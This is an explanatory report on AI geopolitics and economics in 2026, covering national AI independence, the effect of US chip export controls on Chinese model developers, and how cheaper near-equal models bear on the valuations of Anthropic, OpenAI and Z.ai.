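The June restriction strengthened the argument that countries need AI of their own. The first letter made no exception for allies, so customers in France and Japan lost access, as did those in the middle group. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. American companies have a commercial interest in serving foreign customers, who bring in a growing share of their revenue, but the government overrode that interest in June.

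Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States, and Russia and China invested in theirs. Galileo shows that countries can share the cost of independence. But a navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while an AI model falls behind within months, so a shared European model would need continual funding.

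Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard against losing access, because no company or government can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued in March, before the restriction, that a government that holds a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms and doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or finances. Events in June supported this point. The best open models still trail the frontier by several months, and by more in cyber security, so the paper's claim that they have reached it is too strong.

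That gap matters because protection against hacking is one of the main reasons governments want secure access. An older model is good enough for sorting security logs or deciding which software flaws to fix first, but it may be less useful against attackers who have a stronger model, perhaps through a stolen account.

The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and China's government could stop its companies from publishing future versions. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others objected that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights and the computers to run them, rather than rely on a download site.

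### What independence costs

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can't afford to train frontier models. They project that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and say that training also requires gigawatts of electricity and a research staff that few countries have. Judging by chip rental prices, their cost estimate is probably too high for one run, but a leading developer spends far more on everything else than on a single run. Anthropic spent about five times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as Mistral raised in its 2025 funding round.

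A country could wait for training to become cheaper and then build a model equivalent to last year's best. This would give it skilled staff and a fallback, but would often cost more than downloading an open-weight model of similar quality. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more limited forms of independence, with these approximate costs.

| National capability | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
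| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control over data and audits of AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |

Running even a very large model is feasible for a government. Five standard servers with eight H100s each could hold one copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At $30,000 per chip, the 40 chips would cost $1.2 million. Serving a whole government would take many more chips, but far fewer than training a rival to K3.

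A country that uses freely downloaded models would still rely on imported chips. About 70% of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A local company in Malaysia or Brazil would need a US licence for advanced chips even to run a model it had downloaded freely. However, chips already in the country would keep working if the US government later refused to license more, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable as soon as the company switched it off.

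## Whether export controls hold Chinese models back

US export controls probably slow Chinese AI developers, mainly by limiting how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. The controls are less likely to prevent any one training run, because some of the best models of 2026 took less compute than outsiders assumed. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the newest rule, which covers renting chips abroad, is only a few weeks old.

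### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is the difference between how far Chinese models lag today and how far they would lag if American companies could sell Chinese developers any chip. Researchers can measure today's lag, which is about four to eight months, but not the lag without controls. A six-month lag could be due entirely to the controls, or Chinese developers might trail by six months even without them because they have less money.

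Comparing the years before and after October 2022 isn't enough to determine whether export controls hold Chinese models back. Chinese models came much closer to American ones after the first chip rule, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after that rule, setting off a rush of investment in language models in China. The lag might have shrunk faster without the controls. Chinese developers also got around the rules by smuggling chips and renting them abroad, and may have made up for missing chips through distillation. The comparison therefore reflects the effects of leaky controls and provides little evidence of what strict ones would do.

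Access to chips is not enough to keep a developer near the frontier. Amazon and France's Mistral can buy any chip, but Amazon's best open-weight model is further behind the leaders than Moonshot's, and Mistral has no top-ranked model. Moonshot might still do better with Amazon's chips.

### The case that the controls hold developers back

Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 Tencent said that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American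 chip restrictions for the delays.

Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Executives have reasons to blame delays on a lack of chips, since doing so excuses a late product and puts pressure on Washington. But a listed company such as Tencent also has reason not to announce a delay unless it must, because the news can lower its share price.

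Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and says the new limits on foreign computing power could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports stalled models at DeepSeek as well. If distillation had been making up for a shortage of chips, blocking it would worsen the shortage's effects, so the two causes are hard to separate.

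Rationing in 2026 is also consistent with a chip shortage, though American companies ran short too. Chinese models' weaker results on long tasks and private tests are harder to interpret. Training an agent on long tasks takes a lot of compute, because each attempt generates a great deal of text before it earns a reward. A developer with few chips might therefore train mostly on short tasks and do well on the usual tests. But Moonshot's choice to focus on coding, or training on answers from filtered American models, could produce the same results without a chip shortage.

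### The case that they do little or backfire

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics four months after o1-preview appeared. Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. On 23 November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion.

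More efficient training helps a follower catch up only if the leaders don't have it too. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips. Anthropic trained leading models with modest amounts of compute while spending billions of dollars a quarter, so a company doesn't need to be short of compute to use it efficiently.

There is better evidence that the controls encouraged open software and open-weight models. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers copied language model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest when the United States restricted access to computing power. The change was small, about one extra copy per Chinese project every seven weeks. China's government had also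 promoted open-source software before the chip controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

Critics also say the controls guarantee customers for Huawei, whose software improves as more developers use it. China's pursuit of technological self-reliance also predates the controls, however. Jin and colleagues find it among the national priorities of the five-year plan that began in 2016. Even with the extra demand, Huawei still produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, far too little to replace the chips that the controls keep out.

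Earlier restrictions had mixed results. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. A year later China had a machine with Chinese processors that was almost three times as fast. But the restriction can't have started China's work on those processors, because Chinese engineers had already put an earlier one from the same line into a supercomputer in 2011.

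Huawei's phone business offers evidence for both sides. The company survived losing access to TSMC's factories in 2020, but the SMIC-made phone processor it returned with in 2023 was years behind the best. Restrictions on its use of Android also led it to develop its own operating system. In both cases a Chinese substitute appeared within a few years. Building a substitute in three years is a success for the company, but that may be too slow for AI, where leading models are overtaken within months.

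American policy has also weakened the controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the move towards selling China better chips could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This 6.7-fold reduction matches the H200's speed advantage over the H20. The calculation compares single chips, so Chinese developers will gain little if few H200s arrive.

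### Kaplan's disclosure about training compute

Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Kaplan credits better algorithms for this, but the same post calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms also depend on compute, because developers find them by running experiments, which take far more compute in total than the final training run.

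The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 could have used more, and says Fable 5 may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Other companies may also use more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶, the highest figure in the database published by Our World in Data. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, and those for other companies' models could be too.

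The table shows how long such runs would take on H100s working at 30% of their peak speed.

| Training run | Operations | On 50,000 H100s | On 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 78 days | 20 days |
| Nesov's figure for Fable 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 months | 2 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 years | 6 months |

Fifty thousand H100s probably equal only 1 to 3% of Chinese companies' total computing power. A large Chinese developer could therefore manage a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That run would not produce a Claude model, because the developer doesn't know all of Anthropic's methods. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a Chinese developer would need more than 10²⁶ operations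 to reach Claude's level.

Training after pretraining can greatly improve a model's capabilities, even without a better pretrained model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to report that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite its lower pretraining loss. Chips such as the H20 can do much of this later training, so limits on arithmetic speed do less to prevent it.

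Computing power for research and for serving customers is harder to supply than enough for a single training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure, which was close to $40 billion at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. According to You, that spending grows about fourfold a year. A Chinese company may be able to match the run but would struggle to fund the research needed to decide what goes into it.

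### What fewer experiments cost

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how fast a company's methods improve:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tadepalli applies it to Anthropic and concludes that AI assistance explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, because Anthropic's research compute grew at the same time. METR estimates that AI assistance explains 80%. If Tadepalli is right, rules that restrict research compute would slow a developer noticeably.

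Under the same formula, a Chinese developer with equally good researchers but a sixth of an American rival's research compute would improve its methods 45% as fast, since (1/6)^0.45 is about 0.45. With a twelfth of the compute, it would improve them 33% as fast. A developer that relied only on its own discoveries and improved at the 45% pace would fall more than six months further behind every year.

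Chinese models have not fallen behind nearly that fast. So either their developers get much of their progress from other people's work, through published papers, open-weight models and distillation, or research compute matters less than the formula assumes. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Washington and the American AI companies as restricting chips and distillation at the same time. If copying has been making up for a shortage of chips, the gap should widen as copying gets harder.

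Small experiments are also hard to stop with the November rule, because many need fewer chips than its threshold of about 758 H100s and a company could spread them across unconnected providers. The rule restricts single large runs most, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests they are not the main bottleneck. According to IT之家, McCandlish similarly thinks AI safety laws should consider not only the size of single runs but also what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

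Better data on research budgets would help settle how much the controls matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. If Chinese developers did so, outsiders could see whether serving customers was taking compute away from experiments.

### How long a chip takes to affect a model

Export controls take time to affect model releases because buyers have to install the chips, test ideas on them, train a model and prepare it for release. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could legally buy only until October 2023, and released the model 14 months after that. Observers who concluded from V3 that the controls had failed were judging the earlier rule, which allowed H800 sales, because the later ban did not affect chips DeepSeek already had.

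A ban on buying chips affects a company gradually, because its old chips keep working while its rivals buy better ones. Looser rules also take time to have an effect. BIS changed its licensing policy for the H200 only in January 2026, so any chips that reach China under the new policy will mostly affect models from 2027 onwards.

Losing rented chips has a faster effect, because a customer can be cut off in a day. But data centres already above the November threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so some Chinese customers may still have full access. A model that finishes training before then could be released in spring 2027 and show no effect from the rule. The effect should be easier to see in models released in the second half of 2027.

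The rule took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, so it can't explain why Z.ai missed its original date for GLM-5.5. Tencent's delay must also have older causes, such as earlier chip bans or problems with the model itself. The rule may affect rental prices first. An index cited by The Business Times shows that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19, in the weeks after the end of October. The newspaper also reports that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. Prices would fall if Chinese customers left, but new supply could have the same effect.

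### Estimates of the effect

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, forecasts how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies. It counts all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including chips abroad. In the first scenario, President Trump strikes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The forecasts for 2030 depend on how fast China's chip production grows.

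| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, Chinese production grows fast | 2030, it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2027, when Chinese factories can't yet replace the computing power it takes away. By 2030 the result depends more on those factories. The gap in computing power is fivefold with strict enforcement and fast Chinese production, and also with deals and slow Chinese production. If strict enforcement caused Chinese production to succeed, the United States would have no larger lead in computing power by 2030, though its lead would have been larger in the years before.

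Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios is more likely than either one. It forecasts computing power rather than the ability of models, but the catch-up formula gives a rough conversion. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a twelfth of the leader's compute trails by 3.6 months more than one with a seventh. The difference is about five months at the fourfold rate used earlier and two months at the twentyfold rate. This calculation assumes that a developer's training runs shrink in proportion to the national total, which Kaplan's disclosure makes doubtful, and it leaves out the slower discovery of new methods.

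A similar calculation roughly estimates how much the controls have added to China's lag so far. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies still bought that share, they would receive 4.6 to 5.8 million of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, and everyone else would receive three to four times as much as Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's starting point for strict enforcement is a sixfold gap. Widening the gap from three or four times to six adds about three to five months to the lag, or two to six months with the other rates of saving.

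This estimate is probably closer to an upper limit for the effect through training compute. At the price of a B300, that many chips would cost $54 billion to $68 billion in one year, and Chinese companies might not have spent that much. The old revenue share also included gaming chips. Even so, the estimate suggests that the controls could account for a large part of a four-to-eight-month lag, and that on most estimates Chinese models would still trail somewhat without the controls.

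### What each side expects in 2027

Supporters of the controls expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a forecast of up to nine months and attributes the lag to a combination of export controls, the state of China's own chips and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months is only one month longer than the longest recent estimate, CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a single nine-month estimate in 2027 would be weak evidence that the lag had grown.

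Moonshot's own forecast leads to a similar number. If its models are three months behind on release and the next major one comes six months later, they are about six months behind on average over that period. With a year between releases, the average rises to nine months, and the lag reaches fifteen months just before the new model comes out. Smaller updates would reduce both numbers, and another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime.

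The most urgent case for strict controls assumes that AI will soon be able to build its own successors. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many American supporters of tough controls believe the United States has a limited time, perhaps months, to use its advantage in compute before this becomes possible. They fear that a delay would let China take the lead. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the argument wrong.

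Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls regard self-improving AI as a normal stage of development. They expect tighter controls to speed up China's self-reliance and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, a policy that would also benefit Huang's company, Nvidia. If they are right, Chinese developers should be about as far behind in 2027 as they are now, while doing more of their work on Huawei chips. A frontier model that DeepSeek pretrained on Huawei chips and released on time would be strong evidence for their view.

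Comparing companies would be more informative than looking at the national average. If the November rule matters, developers that rent many chips abroad, such as Moonshot, should fall further behind than those that work mainly on chips inside China. If safeguards against distillation matter more, open-weight developers outside China that also learned from American models should fall behind too, even though they can still buy chips.

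## What near-equal models mean for the valuation of AI companies

In early December 2026, investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $3 trillion combined. To justify those valuations, each company needs healthy profit margins and several times its current revenue. Cheaper models that are almost as good make both goals harder to achieve, although Anthropic's sales have grown quickly despite them.

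### How a cheaper rival lowers a company's value

A simple way to value a company is to multiply its yearly profit by a number that reflects how much investors expect that profit to grow:

value = revenue × profit margin × earnings multiple

Suppose a developer sells $100 billion worth of tokens a year at a 30% margin. At an earnings multiple of 25, its profit of $30 billion makes it worth $750 billion. If a rival forces it to cut prices by 20%, the same tokens bring in $80 billion and still cost $70 billion to produce. Profit falls to $10 billion, and the company's value falls by two thirds, to $250 billion.

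The developer could make up for the price cut by selling more tokens. If all its costs grew in proportion to sales, it would have to sell three times as many to earn $30 billion again. But research costs the same however many tokens a company sells. If research accounted for $40 billion of the $70 billion in costs, selling 40% more would be enough.

Open-weight models add to the pressure because any company with enough chips can sell access to them. Companies that host the same model can compete only on price, speed and service. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that models will become a commodity, which they say would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins". But they think the outlook is better than it first appears.

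### What tokens cost

Anthropic cut the price of its best public model by 20% on 9 November 2026. The new price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). This is still twice the price of Anthropic's Opus (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). The table compares output prices, using the rates DeepSeek announced in June.

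| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 |
| Claude Opus | about $20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, busy hours | $1.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, other hours | $0.89 |

Fable 5.2 costs 23 to 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek is an extreme case. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a much stronger model, cost only 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 when it came out in July.

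List prices also overstate what customers pay to run agents, which read the same text many times. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input it has already stored. If an agent using Fable 5.2 reads 100,000 tokens, 95,000 of them stored, and writes 1,000, the cost is about 10 cents, excluding the fee for storing the text. It would be 84 cents if all the input were new. Cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs for a task, and on some of CAISI's tests DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more than a similar American model.

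Anthropic's price cut may not have lowered its margin. The company says Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor. If the same chips now produce 30% more tokens in total, each token costs 23% less to generate, which would more than offset the price cut.

Anthropic's accounts show some pressure on prices. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), contractual discounts and lower prices for new models reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

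### Evidence that customers are switching

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November, concluding that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

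Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the investigation found about the three companies it examined closely. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

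Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. When a company like Airbnb switches to a model it can download, an American developer may lose a sale without a Chinese developer gaining one. The customer keeps the savings, and part of what it still spends goes to chip suppliers.

The chairmen fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models, as rural phone networks did on Huawei's equipment. DoorDash's answers suggest that the risk is smaller for software. The company said replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Such easy switching would also let American developers win customers back, but it makes it hard for any developer to keep customers when a better or cheaper model appears.

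Chinese prices may also rise. According to the chairmen, Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing power. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If low prices depend on subsidies, investors can infer little from them about what tokens will cost in five years.

It is unclear how much business has moved so far. According to the chairmen's report, Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models, but many downloads are only for testing. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models were far from the norm in large companies. PwC's chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, told Kulp that clients often asked about them but were not using them at scale.

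Usage data suggest faster adoption of open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts these models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice what OpenAI processed in March for companies that build its models into their own software. But at an average of $1 per million tokens, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in less than $15 billion a year. Anthropic earned more than that in the third quarter alone. Open-weight models can therefore account for a large share of the world's tokens but only a small share of its spending on AI.

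### The market's reaction to DeepSeek-R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors had seen how little DeepSeek spent on its final training run and feared that developers would need fewer chips.

Nvidia regained about 9% the next day. In July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, and in October it passed $5 trillion. Developers had kept buying chips, partly because reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computing power to answer questions. A cheap model can reduce rival developers' profits and still increase the demand for chips, so Nvidia's share price was a poor measure of the threat to companies like OpenAI.

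R1 was also a weak test of whether a cheap model can take customers from a leading AI company because, according to Cloutier and colleagues, no one used it for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 much stronger competitors, able to do many of the programming and agent tasks that account for Anthropic's growth.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* says that K3 put pressure on American developers' pricing power and valuations, and on the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard, and above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the site's tests of web page design and coding. AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, switched to K3 for many everyday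 tasks within days.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet have publicly traded shares, so there was no market price to show how much investors expected K3 to hurt the two companies. Their sales are a better guide. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, and OpenAI's grew by about 50%. Customers clearly did not leave in large numbers because of K3, although Moonshot's shortage of chips limited how many it could have served at first.

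Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. K3 may have contributed, but other causes are likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that people disliked several versions of Opus, that Fable's rules on retaining customers' data put some people off, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. On this account, Anthropic's main problem that summer was a strong American rival.

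### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), the most any company had ever raised in one, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

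Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That raised the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, and the company was worth about $2.2 trillion. Anthropic had sold only about 5% of its shares in the IPO, so a fairly small group of buyers could greatly affect the price.

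The next table shows the main figures from its share prospectus, in billions of dollars.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 |
| Part of the net loss due to revaluations | 72.4 | 21.9 |

Anthropic's large net losses come mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the shares it may have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

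However, the adjusted profit is too favourable because it excludes the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, which reduce everyone else's stake in the company. It also excludes the cost of matching employees' charitable donations, which was about $2 billion in the third quarter. If only that cost were excluded, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

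### The revenue that the price requires

The valuation formula can be turned round to give the revenue a company needs:

revenue = value / (profit margin × earnings multiple)

At Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion after the first day, a multiple of 25 and a margin of 30%, this is

$1,750 billion / (0.30 × 25) ≈ $233 billion a year

At a margin of 15%, the company would need $467 billion in annual revenue. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, so it would have to grow 3.4-fold in the first case and 6.9-fold in this one. The next table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

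| Growth per quarter | To $233 billion a year | To $467 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, as in the third quarter | 10 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 5.1 years |

Investors pay roughly 25 times yearly profit for a large company with good prospects, and they might pay more for one that is still growing fast. But shareholders also expect a return. If they wanted 10% a year for three years, Anthropic would need to be worth $2.3 trillion by then. At 25 times profit and a 30% profit margin, that would require about $311 billion in yearly revenue.

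Near-equal models affect valuations mainly through the margin. Halving the margin doubles the revenue Anthropic needs, and the price cuts that halve it also make that revenue harder to earn.

Long contracts for computing power make this worse. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic has to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Arrangements worth about $214 billion are either cancellable or not yet active.

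The payments due by 2030 average about $105 billion a year, more than 1.5 times Anthropic's current annual revenue. If sales keep growing, these contracts will replace the expensive short-term computing power that hurt its margin in the third quarter, but Anthropic will still owe much of the money if a cheaper rival takes its customers. Those customers have made few such commitments, since 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services billed by use.

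### OpenAI and Z.ai

OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026) adds that OpenAI had hoped to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

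The $50 billion figure is informal. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which means OpenAI took in about $10 billion, or $40 billion at a yearly rate. Growth during the quarter could explain the difference between $40 billion and $50 billion. But *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's calculation also includes a forecast of customer usage, which could make the figure too high.

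OpenAI also loses much more than Anthropic. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, and it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year. It has reduced the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.25 trillion and its commitments for computing power at about $750 billion. OpenAI also has more than $130 billion in cash, enough for almost three years at this year's rate of spending.

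Z.ai, which gives away the weights of its best models, was worth about $7 billion in January 2026 and $65 billion in July. This ninefold rise suggests that investors expect some of the profits from AI to go to companies behind the leaders. The next table shows the same calculation for all three companies.

| Company | Value | Revenue needed at a 30% margin | Revenue needed at a 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
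| Anthropic, first-day close | $1.75 trillion | $233 billion | $467 billion |
| Anthropic, 4 December | $2.2 trillion | $290 billion | $580 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $167 billion | $333 billion |
| Z.ai, July | $65 billion | $9 billion | $17 billion |

OpenAI's valuation is about 25 times its yearly revenue, and Anthropic's was about 26 times after its first day of trading. The multiples were similar even though Anthropic was growing and close to breaking even while OpenAI had stalled. OpenAI's valuation predates the latest reports about its revenue, and the company may have to accept a lower one in its planned 2027 IPO.

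These valuations can't all be judged separately, because the companies compete for many of the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI would together need about $460 billion in yearly revenue at a 30% margin, four times their current revenue, to justify Anthropic's valuation on 4 December and OpenAI's valuation. If one company reaches the revenue it needs by taking the other's customers, the other's shareholders will lose a great deal.

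### Debt and suppliers that fund their customers

Cloud companies and data centre operators expect income from AI developers' commitments, and they build in advance, partly with borrowed money. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion of outside financing, mostly debt, for one data centre in Louisiana. A company that pays for chips out of profits can absorb a bad investment, but one that has borrowed may have to sell assets or default, passing its losses on to lenders.

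Suppliers also invest in their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it built data centres with Nvidia's chips. Two months later, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. If half of that is profit and investors value the chipmaker at 25 times its profit, its value could rise by $125 billion without any money from outside customers. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and any future sales to the developer. Defenders of these deals say that suppliers know their customers well and that most of the money developers spend on chips comes from elsewhere. Anthropic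 earns $17 billion a quarter from customers, which is more than Nvidia and Microsoft together agreed to invest.

Trouble at one developer can spread through these connections. On 4 December, after the reports of OpenAI's stalled revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had also testified about smuggling the day before, so the fall in Nvidia's shares had at least two causes.

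Export controls are a further risk for Nvidia. Its direct sales to China have already dropped to zero, according to Jensen Huang, and the November rule on remote access threatens its sales in Southeast Asia. Nvidia would benefit if the US and Chinese governments both allowed large sales of the H200.

### Warnings of a bubble

Official warnings about AI shares go back at least a year. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' valuations looked stretched. The head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, compared share prices to those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In December 2025 the Bank cited forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from external financing, mainly debt.

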